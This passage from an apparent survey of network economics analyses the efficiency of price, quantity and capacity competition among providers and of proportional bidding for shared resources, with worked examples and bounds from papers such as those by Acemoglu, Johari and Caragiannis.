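Chawla and Roughgarden, in *Bertrand competition in networks*, allow any arrangement of links and let users value the service differently, from 1 up to some maximum L. Each link has a capacity limit instead of a delay that grows with traffic. A provider must honor its posted price even when its link is full, and pays a heavy penalty if too many users arrive. As a result, no leftover users have to pay a more expensive rival. Such users ruled out every pure equilibrium in the earlier price war.

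The results depend on the number of monopoly links, meaning links that every route from the origin to the destination must cross.

- If there are none, every equilibrium is fully efficient.
- With one, the fraction of the best surplus can fall in proportion to 1/log L, even at the best equilibrium.
- With k monopoly links, where k is 2 or more, the worst equilibrium can achieve almost nothing. The best one can fall in proportion to 1/Lᵏ⁻¹, so each extra monopoly link divides the guarantee by a further factor of L.

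Two links in a row show how the worst case arises. Suppose 99% of users value the journey at 1 and the other 1% at 2, and each link charges 1. Only the 1% travel, and the surplus is 0.02 out of a possible 1.01. These prices are an equilibrium because a link would have to cut its price to zero to attract anyone else. Prices of 1/2 each are also an equilibrium, and everyone then travels, so a mediator could help in this network. In the networks used to prove the bound for the best equilibrium, users' values are spread out so that no such equilibrium exists.

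Networks in which users start from different places can be inefficient even without monopoly links. Chawla and Roughgarden construct examples where users have several separate routes and no single link dominates anybody's capacity, yet even the best equilibrium achieves only a fraction of the optimum that shrinks as a power of L. They attribute the loss to demand that differs between starting points and to congestion in one part of the network that raises prices in another. If demand is uniform and the network has a certain branching shape, the best equilibrium's share of the optimum is at least the share of total demand that the tightest bottleneck can carry.

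*Pricing, Competition, and Routing for Selfish and Strategic Nodes* (Xi and Yeh, 2007) lets each provider post a schedule of payments for different amounts of traffic, instead of one price per unit. The cost-minimizing routing is then always an equilibrium, so the price of stability is 1. There can also be inefficient equilibria. When providers compete directly for one sender's traffic, one provider carries all of it in every inefficient equilibrium. If marginal costs are concave and there are n providers, the total cost is at most n times the minimum. For example, if n identical providers each have a cost of t² for traffic t, sending one unit through a single provider costs 1, while splitting it evenly costs 1/n. If marginal costs are convex, the ratio has no upper limit.

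### Users who value the service differently

The monopolist in the parallel-link model is efficient because every user has the same reservation value, so it can charge all of them up to the limit without losing any. If values differ, a high price also turns users away. In *Price competition with elastic traffic*, Ozdaglar lets users choose how much traffic to send and proves a bound of 2/3 on efficiency when the demand curve is concave. The bound is exact for any number of links and providers, whether or not empty links have a delay.

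Even without congestion, a single provider's pricing can reduce total surplus to 2/3 of its maximum. Suppose half the users value the service at 1 and the other half have values spread evenly between 0 and 1. At price p, a fraction 1 − p/2 of users buy, so revenue is p − p²/2, which is highest at p = 1. At that price the provider serves half the users and total surplus is 1/2, compared with 3/4 if everyone were served.

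The comparison between monopoly and duopoly can also reverse when users value the service differently. Take two links that each have a delay of x, and users whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A single owner of both links charges 1/2 and serves 1/3 of the users, achieving 88.9% of the maximum surplus. If two rivals own one link each, they charge 1/3 and together serve 4/9 of the users, achieving 98.8%. The finding that competition reduces efficiency therefore applies to markets where price hardly affects how many people use the service.

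Even in such markets, users have reason to prefer the duopoly. In the example with delays of x²/3 and 2x/3, splitting the ownership reduces surplus by 1.2% of its maximum but lets users keep a third of what remains, whereas a monopolist would leave them nothing. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar expect prices to be generally lower under duopoly. The worst case for efficiency is an exception, because users there pay their full reservation value under either form of ownership. The providers bear the whole loss of 1/6, jointly earning 5/6 instead of 1.

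Sharper differences among users weaken the guarantee further. *Efficiency and complexity of price competition among single-product vendors* (Caragiannis, Krimpas and colleagues, 2015) considers sellers without congestion and buyers of n types, where all buyers of one type value each product alike. With one type, an equilibrium always exists and is efficient, but with two types there may be no equilibrium. Any equilibrium achieves at least 1/n of the maximum surplus, and even a market with one seller can come close to that limit. Suppose a product costs nothing to make, 100 buyers value it at 0.99 and one buyer values it at 101. The seller earns 99.99 by charging 0.99 and serving everyone, or 101 by charging 101 and serving only the one buyer. It therefore charges 101, and the surplus is 101 out of a possible 200.

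The proof pairs each buyer type with the seller that could serve it best. The type's surplus plus that seller's profit must be at least the largest surplus the type could generate, since otherwise the seller would gain by undercutting to win those buyers. Summing this inequality over all types counts each seller's profit at most n times, which gives the bound.

### Choosing quantities instead of prices

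Providers may also compete in quantities, as in Cournot's model. *Efficiency Analysis of Cournot Competition in Service Industries with Congestion* (Perakis and Sun, 2017) studies providers with differentiated services whose users dislike both price and congestion. If each provider's congestion depends only on its own output, competition loses at most 25% of the maximum surplus, however convex the congestion costs are. A monopolist with a linear demand curve and no congestion loses the same 25%. The earlier Cournot markets with unequal unit costs can lose a third, so the 25% bound cannot cover them.

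No fixed efficiency guarantee exists if one provider's traffic also slows down the others. Perakis and Sun find that efficiency then depends on how large this spillover is compared with the benefit to consumers. Suppose the delay at every provider is 9 times the total traffic Q, and users will accept a combined price and delay of 1 − Q. With very many providers, the price falls to almost nothing and users keep joining until 1/10 of them are served. The market then achieves 19% of the maximum surplus, which a planner would reach by serving 1/19. A single provider would serve 1/20 and achieve 99.75% of the maximum. A shared bottleneck is therefore a stronger case against competition than parallel links, where the loss never exceeds about 17%.

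### Caps and subsidies

*Competition in Parallel Serial Networks* concludes that networks with links both in parallel and in series may need some regulation. One option is a single cap on all prices. Harks, Schröder and Vermeulen (2018), in *Toll Caps in Privatized Road Networks*, study which cap minimizes total congestion on parallel links, and give an algorithm that finds it when delays are affine and every link carries traffic.

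In the example with delays of x²/3 and 2x/3, a price cap of 4/9 restores the optimum exactly. Provider 1 would like to charge more, so it charges the cap. Provider 2's best response is 0.37, and at those prices 2/3 of the users choose link 1. Each user's combined price and delay falls from 0.72 to 0.59. The regulator has to know the delay functions to find this cap. A cap above 0.61 would change nothing, and a cap of zero would make both links free, with 73% of users on link 1.

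Caragiannis and colleagues show that subsidies to selected sellers who keep their prices low can turn the efficient assignment of buyers into an equilibrium, even in markets that otherwise have no equilibrium. They also show that the smallest sufficient subsidy is hard to compute, even approximately.

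## Providers that build capacity before setting prices

In the previous section, providers competed with links that already existed. Providers also decide how much to build, usually well before they set prices. A network operator may take years to lay cable but can change its prices overnight. Acemoglu and colleagues study a game in which providers choose capacity first and prices second, and find that the price of anarchy and the price of stability differ widely. The worst equilibrium can achieve almost none of the possible surplus, while the best one, with two providers, always achieves at least 83%.

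### The two-stage game

Two providers simultaneously choose how much capacity to build, at a cost per unit of γ₁ for provider 1 and γ₂ for provider 2. They then see each other's capacities and simultaneously set prices. The market is otherwise the same as in the earlier price war, with one unit of users who each have a reservation value of 1, no delay, and no cost of serving a user once the capacity exists. Provider 1 has the lower cost, so a planner would have it build one unit and serve everyone, for a surplus of 1 − γ₁.

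The game simplifies a 1983 model by the economists Kreps and Scheinkman, in which firms that build capacity and then compete on price reach the same outcome as in Cournot's competition in quantities.

The price stage therefore works as before. If the capacities add up to at most 1, both providers charge 1 and sell all their capacity. If they add up to more, the larger provider's expected revenue equals the demand its rival cannot serve.

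In equilibrium the capacities must add up to exactly 1. If they added up to less, a provider could build a little more and sell it at a price of 1, which is more than it costs to build. If they added up to more, the larger provider could cut back until the total was 1. This would save building costs without reducing its revenue, which depends only on its rival's capacity.

The remaining question is how the providers can divide the market. The larger one never gains by expanding, for the reason just given. Suppose the smaller one has capacity c and a unit cost of γ, and it adds a small amount δ. Its rival, with capacity 1 − c, can still earn 1 − c − δ by charging 1, so it will not charge less than 1 − δ/(1 − c). The smaller provider can sell everything at just under that price, and the formulas for the price war show that it can expect no more. Its revenue becomes

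(c + δ) × (1 − δ/(1 − c)).

It gains about δ on the new units and loses about δc/(1 − c) on the old ones. Expansion does not pay if the difference is at most the building cost γδ, which means

c/(1 − c) ≥ 1 − γ.

The smaller provider must therefore have at least 1 − γ times the larger one's capacity, and at least (1 − γ)/(2 − γ) of the market. Larger expansions are no better, since the profit from expanding is concave in δ. If the smaller provider overtook its rival, its revenue would return to c but its costs would be higher.

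Every division that respects this floor is an equilibrium. An equal split always does, so the game always has a pure equilibrium.

### How a price war protects a bad division

In each of these equilibria, both providers sell out at the highest price users will pay, and both would like more customers at that price. Neither can gain them by building more capacity, because every user already has a provider. Extra capacity would start a price war, lowering the price of the units the provider was already selling. The threat of a price war is credible because, once the excess capacity exists, the providers have no better response than to cut prices. This threat deters the low-cost provider as well as the high-cost one, so the market can remain divided in a way that wastes money.

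The threat is weaker against a small provider. A large provider that faces a little extra capacity would rather keep its price high and lose a few users than cut the price for everyone. A provider much smaller than its rival can therefore expand at little risk, which is why the floor exists and why every provider with a cost below 1 builds some capacity. If any excess capacity drove the price to zero, there would be no floor and every division of the market would be an equilibrium.

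Suppose the unit costs are 0.1 and 0.6. Provider 1's share can be as low as 0.9/1.9, or 47%, and provider 2's as low as 0.4/1.4, or 29%. The best possible surplus is 0.9.

| Provider 1's share | Provider 1's profit | Provider 2's profit | Fraction of best surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47.4% | 0.426 | 0.211 | 70.8% |
| 50% | 0.450 | 0.200 | 72.2% |
| 60% | 0.540 | 0.160 | 77.8% |
| 71.4% | 0.643 | 0.114 | 84.1% |

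In the top row, provider 1 could build another 0.05 units of capacity for 0.005, but it doesn't because the price war would cut its profit from 0.426 to 0.422. Users pay their full reservation value in every row, so they get no surplus. The whole loss comes from provider 2 spending 0.5 more on each of its users than provider 1 would.

### The worst equilibrium

Acemoglu and colleagues show that efficiency can get arbitrarily close to zero when both costs are close to the reservation value. Suppose the costs are 1 − ε and 1 − ε² for a small number ε. Each user then yields a surplus of ε with provider 1 but only ε² with provider 2. Provider 1's share of users can be as low as ε/(1 + ε), which makes the total surplus 2ε²/(1 + ε). The best possible surplus is ε, so the fraction achieved is 2ε/(1 + ε), which approaches zero as ε does.

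| ε | Unit costs | Provider 1's lowest share | Fraction of best surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.75 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.99 | 9.1% | 18.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 and 0.9999 | 1.0% | 2.0% |

Provider 1's floor is low because each extra unit costs almost as much as a user will pay for it. Even a mild price war therefore makes expansion unprofitable, so nearly all users stay with a provider that creates almost no surplus.

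The price of anarchy over all costs is therefore 0, but equilibria achieve close to none of the best surplus only when even the low-cost provider is barely viable. The fraction achieved is at least provider 1's share, which is at least (1 − γ₁)/(2 − γ₁). If provider 1's cost is at most half of the reservation value, every equilibrium achieves at least a third of the best surplus.

The loss in money is also small in the extreme cases. When ε is 0.01, the market loses 98% of its surplus, but that loss is less than 1% of what users pay. The largest loss in money arises when provider 1's cost is close to 0 and provider 2's is close to 1. The providers may then split the market equally, which wastes half of the users' reservation value and achieves half of the best surplus.

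### The best equilibrium

In the best equilibrium provider 1 is as large as possible and provider 2 is at its floor. Write m = 1 − γ₂ for provider 2's margin at a price of 1. Its capacity is m times provider 1's, so the shares are 1/(1 + m) and m/(1 + m). Each user of provider 2 costs society γ₂ − γ₁ more than necessary, and the lost fraction of the best surplus is

(γ₂ − γ₁)/(1 − γ₁) × m/(1 + m).

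This gets smaller as γ₁ rises, so the worst case has γ₁ close to 0. The loss is then m(1 − m)/(1 + m). It is largest when m² + 2m − 1 = 0, which gives m = √2 − 1 and γ₂ = 2 − √2, or about 0.59. The loss there is 3 − 2√2, or 17.2%. The best equilibrium therefore always achieves at least 2√2 − 2, or 82.8%, and no higher guarantee is possible.

| Provider 2's cost (provider 1's is near 0) | Provider 2's share | Fraction of best surplus |
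|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 44.4% | 91.1% |
| 0.4 | 37.5% | 85.0% |
| 0.586 | 29.3% | 82.8% |
| 0.8 | 16.7% | 86.7% |
| 0.95 | 4.8% | 95.5% |

A cheap rival wastes little on each user, and an expensive one serves few users, so the loss is largest in between.

The same figure, 2√2 − 2, appeared in the previous section as the guarantee for parallel links that have some delay even when empty. The algebra is identical, with provider 2's building cost in place of the delay on its link. In both markets, a low-cost provider charges the full reservation value, and a worse rival keeps a share of users that shrinks as its disadvantage grows.

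### More providers make the guarantee weaker

With N providers, Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the capacities again add up to 1. Their condition on shares simplifies to the same rule as before, that each provider's capacity must be at least a fraction 1 − γᵢ of the largest provider's. The worst equilibrium can still achieve almost none of the optimal surplus.

For the best equilibrium, suppose provider 1's cost is close to 0 and the other N − 1 providers all have the same margin m. Provider 1's share is at most 1/(1 + (N − 1)m), and the fraction of the best surplus achieved is

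(1 + (N − 1)m²)/(1 + (N − 1)m).

The lowest value is 2(√N − 1)/(N − 1) = 2/(√N + 1), which occurs at m = 1/(√N + 1). Acemoglu and colleagues prove that no other combination of costs gives a lower value. Their abstract describes this figure as the efficiency loss, but it is the fraction achieved.

| Providers | Guaranteed fraction of best surplus | Rivals' cost in the worst case | Provider 1's share | Each rival's share |
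|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.8% | 0.59 | 70.7% | 29.3% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 0.67 | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| 9 | 50.0% | 0.75 | 33.3% | 8.3% |
| 100 | 18.2% | 0.91 | 10.0% | 0.9% |

Every provider can gain a foothold in proportion to the largest provider's size, because a large provider will not start a serious price war over a small rival. One foothold does limited harm, but ninety-nine of them leave the low-cost provider with a tenth of the market, even in the best equilibrium.

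The best equilibrium also becomes less efficient as N grows when costs are fixed rather than set to the worst case for each N. If the rivals' cost stays at 0.6 and provider 1's is near 0, the best equilibrium achieves 83% of the optimum with one rival, 67% with three and 53% with nine. As the number of rivals grows, this share approaches 40%, which is what the rivals would achieve without provider 1.

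The loss depends on how efficient the new providers are, as in the Cournot markets with unequal costs. If one of the nine rivals also had a cost near 0, the best equilibrium would achieve 63% instead of 53%. If all ten providers had the same cost, nothing would be wasted however they divided the market.

### Letting the low-cost provider build first

Because the price of anarchy and the price of stability differ, a regulator may be able to improve efficiency by steering providers toward a better equilibrium. Acemoglu and colleagues propose having providers choose capacities one after another, starting with the lowest-cost provider. With two providers, they conclude that provider 1 builds the same share as in the best equilibrium, 1/(2 − γ₂), and that provider 2 fills the rest of the market. In the example with costs of 0.1 and 0.6, those shares would be 71% and 29%.

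This conclusion needs a correction because the proof leaves out the fact that provider 2 builds less when provider 1 builds more. If provider 1's capacity c₁ is above 1/(2 − γ₂), provider 2's best response is to build (1 − γ₂c₁)/2. Each extra unit that provider 1 builds costs it γ₁ and reduces provider 2's capacity by γ₂/2, which raises provider 1's revenue by the same amount. If γ₁ is less than γ₂/2, provider 1 keeps building until it can serve the entire market.

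In the example, provider 1 builds a capacity of 1 and provider 2 responds by building 0.2. Provider 1 earns 0.70, more than the 0.643 it would earn in the best equilibrium of the original game. Its extra capacity stands idle but keeps provider 2 small, and total surplus is 87% of the maximum instead of 84%. Prices fall below the reservation value, so users keep a surplus of about 0.04.

Idle capacity does not always improve efficiency. If provider 1's cost were 0.25 instead of 0.1, it would still build one unit, and the market would achieve 84% of the maximum surplus, compared with 87% in the best equilibrium of the original game.

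Even with the correction, the sequential game still guarantees at least 2√2 − 2 of the best surplus over all possible costs. The low-cost leader does choose the best equilibrium when γ₁ is at least half of γ₂. The game comes close to the minimum when provider 2's cost is 0.59 and provider 1's is just under half of that. Apart from ties, the sequential game has only one equilibrium outcome, so nobody has to propose which equilibrium to play.

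To use the remedy, a regulator has to know which provider has the lower cost, but not what the costs are. If the regulator chose wrongly in the example and let provider 2 move first, provider 2 would build capacity for 53% of the market, provider 1 would fill the rest, and the result would be the worst equilibrium of the original game.

The regulator cannot just ask the providers which of them should go first, because each earns more by going first. Provider 2 would earn 0.21 as the leader and 0.04 as the follower. An auction for the right to go first would work in this example, because provider 1 gains 0.27 from going first and provider 2 gains 0.17.

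Sometimes the low-cost provider builds first without a regulator, as when a low-cost incumbent built its network before an entrant arrived. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that the entrant may instead have the lower cost, for instance because it uses newer technology, in which case the providers have built in the wrong order.

The leader's capacity must also be visible and hard to reverse. Once provider 2 has built 0.2, provider 1 would like to sell the 0.2 units it does not need. If it could, provider 2 would expect the sale and build more.

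### Choosing capacity and price at the same time

If providers choose capacity and price at the same time, the game has no pure equilibrium. Acemoglu and colleagues prove this for two or more providers whose costs lie between zero and the reservation value.

In a pure equilibrium, no provider would have spare capacity, since it would not build units it could not use, and no users would go unserved, since a provider would add units to serve them. The capacities would therefore have to add up to 1, with every price equal to the reservation value. But then any provider could build enough for the whole market, cut its price slightly and take every user. For example, if two providers have unit costs of 0.1 and 0.6 and split the market equally, provider 2 earns 0.20. It would earn 0.39 by building one unit and charging 0.99.

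In the two-stage game this move fails, because provider 1 would see the new capacity and cut its own price before any users chose. So the stability of the two-stage market depends on rivals having time to respond. Acemoglu and colleagues consider it more realistic for firms to choose capacity first and price second, since firms can change prices much more often than capacities. They also conclude that regulators of industries with heavy investment should not let firms change both at once. A provider that signed up customers at a fixed price before building anything would be making this kind of move.

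The hard capacity limit is part of the reason an equilibrium may not exist. In the market that Harks and Schedel study, firms also choose capacity and price simultaneously, but delay rises linearly with use and an equilibrium always exists.

### Identical providers with congestion

Johari, Weintraub and Van Roy (2010), in *Investment and Market Structure in Industries with Congestion*, study providers that choose their prices and how much to spend on capacity at the same time, when service gets worse gradually as more people use it. Their examples are Wi-Fi hotspots and cloud computing, where a provider can add equipment almost as quickly as it can change a price. Once the providers have chosen, users settle into a Wardrop equilibrium. If the providers are identical and total congestion costs satisfy certain convexity conditions, there is at most one pure equilibrium, and any such equilibrium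 is symmetric. When all users must be served, this equilibrium is efficient.

A provider can charge for every improvement it makes. If extra spending cuts delay by an amount worth 1 cent to each user, the provider can raise its price by 1 cent without losing anyone. It therefore spends exactly as much as a planner would to serve the same users. Identical providers also divide the users equally, as the planner would.

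Suppose the delay at a provider is its number of users divided by its spending, and there is one unit of users. The sum of total delay and spending is lowest when a provider with x users spends x, which gives each user a delay of 1. With two providers, each serves half of the users, spends 1/2 and charges 2. With ten, each spends 1/10 and charges 1.11. Total delay plus spending is 2 in both cases, the minimum, so extra providers help users without changing the total surplus.

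The outcome is no longer fully efficient when demand responds to price. The providers still serve their users at the lowest cost, but they serve too few people. Johari and colleagues give an example with linear demand and two providers. Provider 1 has a total cost of 0.77 per user, including congestion and investment, and provider 2's cost varies.

| Provider 2's cost per user | Users of providers 1 and 2 | Surplus lost |
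|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 0.95 and 0.95 | 2.1% |
| 1.1 | 1.07 and 0.62 | 14.7% |
| 2.0 | 1.12 and 0 | 25% |

In the middle row, most of the loss comes from provider 2 serving users at a higher cost than provider 1. In the bottom row, provider 2 is too inefficient to enter, so provider 1 acts as a monopolist and a quarter of the surplus is lost, as is usual under linear demand. An inefficient provider can therefore end up with no users in this market, whereas in the two-stage game it always serves some.

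An equilibrium may not exist if congestion rises steeply. In another example from the same paper, two identical providers share 10 users, and delay equals the number of users raised to the sixth power, divided by spending. In the only candidate for an equilibrium, each provider charges 671, spends 280 and earns 3,075. But one of them could earn 3,222 by charging 1,367, spending 20.5 and keeping only 2.37 users, because the users who left would overload its rival. If delay equals the number of users raised to the power q, divided by spending, an equilibrium always exists with at least q + 1 providers.

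The convexity conditions also exclude ordinary waiting lines. Waiting times fall when providers pool their capacity, so a single large provider is cheapest and a natural monopoly tends to emerge. The results apply better to services that reject requests when they are full.

Entry can be inefficient even among identical providers. In the example with linear delay, each of N providers earns 1/(N(N − 1)). If the entry fee is 0.01, ten providers enter and spend 0.10 on fees, although a single provider could serve everybody at the same cost and pay only one fee. Johari and colleagues find more generally that too many firms tend to enter, and that the loss disappears as the entry fee falls to zero. With a fee of 0.0001 in the example, a hundred providers would enter and spend 0.01 in total.

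### Congestion when capacity comes first

The efficiency of identical providers depends on their choosing capacity and price at the same time. *Prices, capacities and service quality in a congestible Bertrand duopoly* (De Borger and Van Dender, 2005) models two facilities, such as neighboring airports or ports, that choose capacity first and prices afterwards. Even if the facilities are identical, they build too little, and users wait longer than they would at the social optimum. A monopolist that owned both would provide the optimal quality of service, but at a higher price.

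The linear example shows why. Suppose users will accept a combined price and delay of up to 5. Starting from the efficient spending of 1/2 each, provider 1 commits to spending only 1/4. Its users now face a longer delay, which makes it a weaker competitor, and both providers raise their prices from 2, provider 1 to 2.67 and provider 2 to 3.33. Provider 1's profit rises from 0.50 to 0.94. If provider 2's price had stayed at 2, as it does when providers choose spending and prices simultaneously, the same cut in spending would have lowered provider 1's profit to at most 0.42.

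Each provider therefore builds less to soften the price competition that follows. For the same reason, De Borger and Van Dender find that a higher cost of capacity can increase both providers' profits, since it commits both to building less.

Their model can also have several equilibria. When capacity is cheap, only the unequal equilibria are stable, even though the facilities start out identical. One facility becomes large and charges a high price for short waits, while the other stays small and charges less for longer waits.

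## Providers that bid for a shared resource

Providers also compete to buy limited resources, such as network capacity, computing time and radio bandwidth. A simple way to divide such a resource is to let each provider offer a sum of money and give it a share of the resource equal to its share of the total money offered. When bidders understand how their bids affect the price, this rule guarantees at least 3/4 of the best possible surplus.

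### Sharing in proportion to bids

Bidder i pays its bid wᵢ and receives the share xᵢ = wᵢ/W of one unit of the resource, where W is the sum of all bids. Everyone therefore pays the same price, W per unit. The mathematician Frank Kelly proposed this rule for communication networks in the 1990s. Each bidder sends a single number, and the seller only has to add the numbers up.

Hajek and Gopalakrishnan suggested in 2002, according to Johari, that small Internet providers could bid in this way for capacity from larger upstream providers. Computer scientists have studied the same rule for sharing computer time. Christodoulou, Sgouritsa and Tang (2015), in *On the Efficiency of the Proportional Allocation Mechanism for Divisible Resources*, note that several distributed computing systems have used the rule to allocate resources.

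Let vᵢ(x) be bidder i's value for a share x, and suppose each extra bit adds value, but never more than the bit before. The seller has no costs and payments cancel, so the surplus is the sum of the bidders' values. A planner would divide the resource so that every bidder with a positive share has the same marginal value, and nobody left out has a higher one.

Bidders who ignore their effect on the price reach this optimum. If a bidder believes the price will stay at W, it expects an extra dollar to buy 1/W units, so it raises its bid until its marginal value equals W. All active bidders do the same, so their marginal values are equal. For example, suppose bidder 1 values the resource at 1 per unit and bidder 2 at 1/2 per unit. The price settles at 1, and bidder 1 gets the whole resource.

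### Bidders who anticipate the price

In reality an extra dollar buys less than 1/W units, because it also raises the price of the units the bidder was already getting. If the others bid B in total, a bidder's share is w/(w + B). This rises at the rate B/W², which equals (1 − x)/W. A bidder that understands this stops when

v′(x) × (1 − x) = W,

where v′ is its marginal value. A bidder with a tiny share behaves almost like a price taker, while one with half of the resource bids as if its marginal value were half of what it is.

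In the example, the condition gives 1 − x₁ = (1 − x₂)/2, so bidder 1 gets 2/3 of the resource and bidder 2 gets 1/3. The price is 1/3 and the bids are 2/9 and 1/9. The surplus is 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6, compared with 1 if bidder 1 had everything. Bidder 1 would gain value by taking more from bidder 2, but the extra payment would cancel the gain.

Johari presents an argument, due to Hajek and Gopalakrishnan, which shows that an equilibrium always exists and is unique if there are at least two bidders. Replace each value vᵢ(x) with a modified value whose slope is vᵢ′(x)(1 − x):

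(1 − x) × vᵢ(x) + ∫₀ˣ vᵢ(z) dz.

This slope is strictly decreasing, so the modified values are strictly concave, and exactly one division of the resource maximizes their sum. At that division, the modified slopes of all active bidders are equal, and no other bidder has a higher one. This is the equilibrium condition, with the common slope as the price. Each bidder's bid is their share times the price. At least two bidders must be active, since the modified slope of a bidder with the whole resource would be zero.

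With only one bidder there is no equilibrium. Any positive bid wins the whole resource, so the bidder always prefers to bid a little less, but a bid of zero wins nothing.

If values are never negative, each modified value lies between half the true value and the full true value. The division that maximizes the modified sum therefore achieves at least half of the best surplus, though the exact bound is higher.

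### Why the loss is at most a quarter

Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004) proved the bound of 3/4 in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*. The proof has three steps.

1. **Only straight-line values matter.** Replace each value curve with its tangent at the equilibrium share. The equilibrium stays the same, because its condition involves only the slope there. The value at equilibrium stays the same too, but the best possible surplus can only rise, because a concave curve lies below its tangent. Now move each tangent down so that it passes through zero. This subtracts the same amount from the equilibrium surplus and the best surplus, which can only lower their ratio.
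2. **One bidder has the highest slope.** Choose the units of money so that this slope is 1, and let d be that bidder's equilibrium share. The best surplus is 1, because a planner would give this bidder everything. The equilibrium condition makes the price 1 − d.
3. **The other bidders value the rest at no less than the price.** An active bidder with share x has a slope of (1 − d)/(1 − x), which is at least 1 − d. The remaining 1 − d of the resource is therefore worth at least (1 − d)².

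The equilibrium achieves at least d + (1 − d)², which has a minimum of 3/4 at d = 1/2. The equilibrium comes close to this minimum only if the other bidders' slopes are close to the price, which requires each of them to have a very small share.

*Welfare guarantees for proportional allocations* (Caragiannis and Voudouris, 2014) gives an example with one large bidder, who values the resource at 1 per unit, and ten small bidders, who each value it at 10/19 per unit. In equilibrium the large bidder bids 1/4 and each small one bids 1/40, so the price is 1/2. The large bidder gets half of the resource and each small bidder gets 1/20. At these shares, each bidder's value times the fraction of the resource it doesn't get equals the price: 1 × (1 − 1/2) = 1/2 for the large bidder and 10/19 × (1 − 1/20) = 1/2 for each small one. The surplus is 1/2 + 1/2 × 10/19, or 76.3% of the maximum. If the large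 bidder raised its bid to 0.30, its share would grow to 54.5%, but its payoff would fall from 0.250 to 0.245.

A slightly different value for the small bidders makes the loss a little larger. The table shows the worst case for each number of small bidders, calculated from Johari's formula.

| Small bidders | Value per unit to each of them | Large bidder's share | Fraction of best surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
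| 1 | 0.41 | 70.7% | 82.8% |
| 2 | 0.45 | 63.3% | 79.8% |
| 10 | 0.49 | 53.5% | 76.2% |
| 100 | 0.50 | 50.4% | 75.1% |

The proof also bounds the loss in a particular market. Since d + (1 − d)² equals 1 − d(1 − d), the lost fraction is at most d(1 − d), where d is the largest share any bidder gets. If the largest share is 10% or 90%, the market loses at most 9%. An observer can calculate this bound from the largest share, without knowing anyone's values.

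### What the seller earns

Bidders gain from anticipating the price partly at the seller's expense. In the example with values of 1 and 1/2, price takers would pay the seller 1, while bidders who anticipate the price pay 1/3. Johari proves that the seller always earns less from such bidders than from price takers, and can lose almost all of its revenue. If bidder 2's value were 0.01, the seller would earn about 0.01, although the market would achieve 99% of the maximum surplus. When values are linear, revenue is at least half the second-highest value, which is what a second-price auction of the whole resource would raise.

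An upstream provider that earns so little might advertise less capacity than it has. Johari shows that this would not raise its revenue if each bidder's value is linear in the capacity it receives, because revenue is then proportional to the advertised capacity. With curved values, it can. Suppose the seller has 1.6 units, and each of two identical bidders has a marginal value that falls steadily from 1 at zero units to 0 at one unit. The seller earns 0.16 if it offers everything and 0.25 if it offers only one unit, but offering one unit reduces the surplus by 22%.

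### Supply that responds to the price

*Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game: The Case of Elastic Supply*, by Johari, Mannor and Tsitsiklis, studies a seller who can vary the quantity for sale. The seller's marginal cost starts at zero and rises at a rate that never falls as supply grows. The seller supplies the quantity at which the price equals marginal cost and the bids add up to the price times the quantity. Bidders who take the price as given again reach the optimum. Those who anticipate their effect on the price achieve at least 4√2 − 5, or about 65.7%, of the best possible surplus, so the loss is at most about 34%.

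The following market can come arbitrarily close to that figure. The seller can supply up to one unit, and its marginal cost rises linearly from 0 to 0.59 at that limit. One large bidder values the resource at 1 per unit, and very many small bidders value it at just over 0.59. In equilibrium the price is 0.59, and the large bidder gets 41% of the unit. The bidders' values add up to 0.76 and supply costs 0.29, which leaves a surplus of 0.46. A planner would give the whole unit to the large bidder, for a surplus of 1 − 0.29 = 0.71.

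The division of the unit wastes 0.24, slightly less than the 0.25 in the worst case with fixed supply. The equilibrium still achieves a lower fraction of the best surplus, because the cost of supply reduces both surpluses and a similar waste is then a larger part of the best surplus. Johari and colleagues show that if the marginal cost is a power of the quantity, the worst-case loss tends to 25% as the power grows and the cost curve approaches a fixed limit on supply, which is consistent with the result for fixed supply.

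### Several resources and uncertain bidders

A company that sends data across a network needs capacity on several links at once. If it bids separately on each link, the 3/4 guarantee still holds, but an equilibrium may not exist. This is because a link that only one company wants has the same problem as a market with one bidder. Johari solves this by letting a company request free capacity on any link where nobody else bids.

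Caragiannis and Voudouris show that randomizing adds no new equilibria on a single resource, so the bound of 3/4 also covers mixed equilibria. For coarse correlated equilibria, and for bidders who know their own values but only the probabilities of other bidders' values, they prove a bound of 1/2, up from 26.8% in earlier work.

Their proof resembles the earlier one for auctions. Suppose the optimum gives a bidder the share z, and the others' bids add up to B on average. The bidder could bid zB. If the others bid exactly B, it would receive z/(1 + z), which is at least half of z and therefore worth at least half as much to it as z. Caragiannis and Voudouris prove that its expected value is still at least that high when the others' total is random. Summing over all bidders shows that their payoffs plus the seller's revenue come to at least half of the best surplus. The market with one large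 bidder and many small ones shows that this method cannot give a better constant. Their paper left open whether the true figure is higher than one half.

Private information reduces efficiency much more when a bidder needs several resources together. Christodoulou and colleagues give an example with m resources and two bidders. Bidder 1 needs equal amounts of all the resources, and its value is its smallest share. Bidder 2 wants just one resource, which it values at 1/√m per unit, and only bidder 2 knows which one it is. With 100 resources, bidder 1 has to spread its money over all of them, while bidder 2 bids only on the one it wants and outbids bidder 1 there by ten to one. Bidder 1 wins the other 99 resources, but its small share of the last one limits its value. The surplus is 2/11, or 18% of the maximum, and it tends to zero as the number of resources grows.

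This cannot happen if two bundles of resources are never worth more together than separately. Christodoulou and colleagues prove that the rule then guarantees one half, even with private information, and that no other rule with a comparably simple form of bidding can guarantee more.

A bidder with a small budget may value the resource highly but be unable to outbid the others, so researchers often measure efficiency by counting each bidder's value only up to its budget. By that measure, Caragiannis and Voudouris guarantee 36% of the optimum, and Christodoulou and colleagues raise the figure to 38%. No guarantee can exceed 50%, but the examples that show this can look much more efficient when value is counted in full. Suppose bidder 1 values the resource at 1 per unit and has a budget of 0.083, while bidder 2 values it at 0.1 per unit and has plenty of money. In equilibrium, bidder 1 gets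 91% of the resource. This outcome is 53% efficient if bidder 1's value counts only up to 0.083, and 92% efficient if it counts in full.

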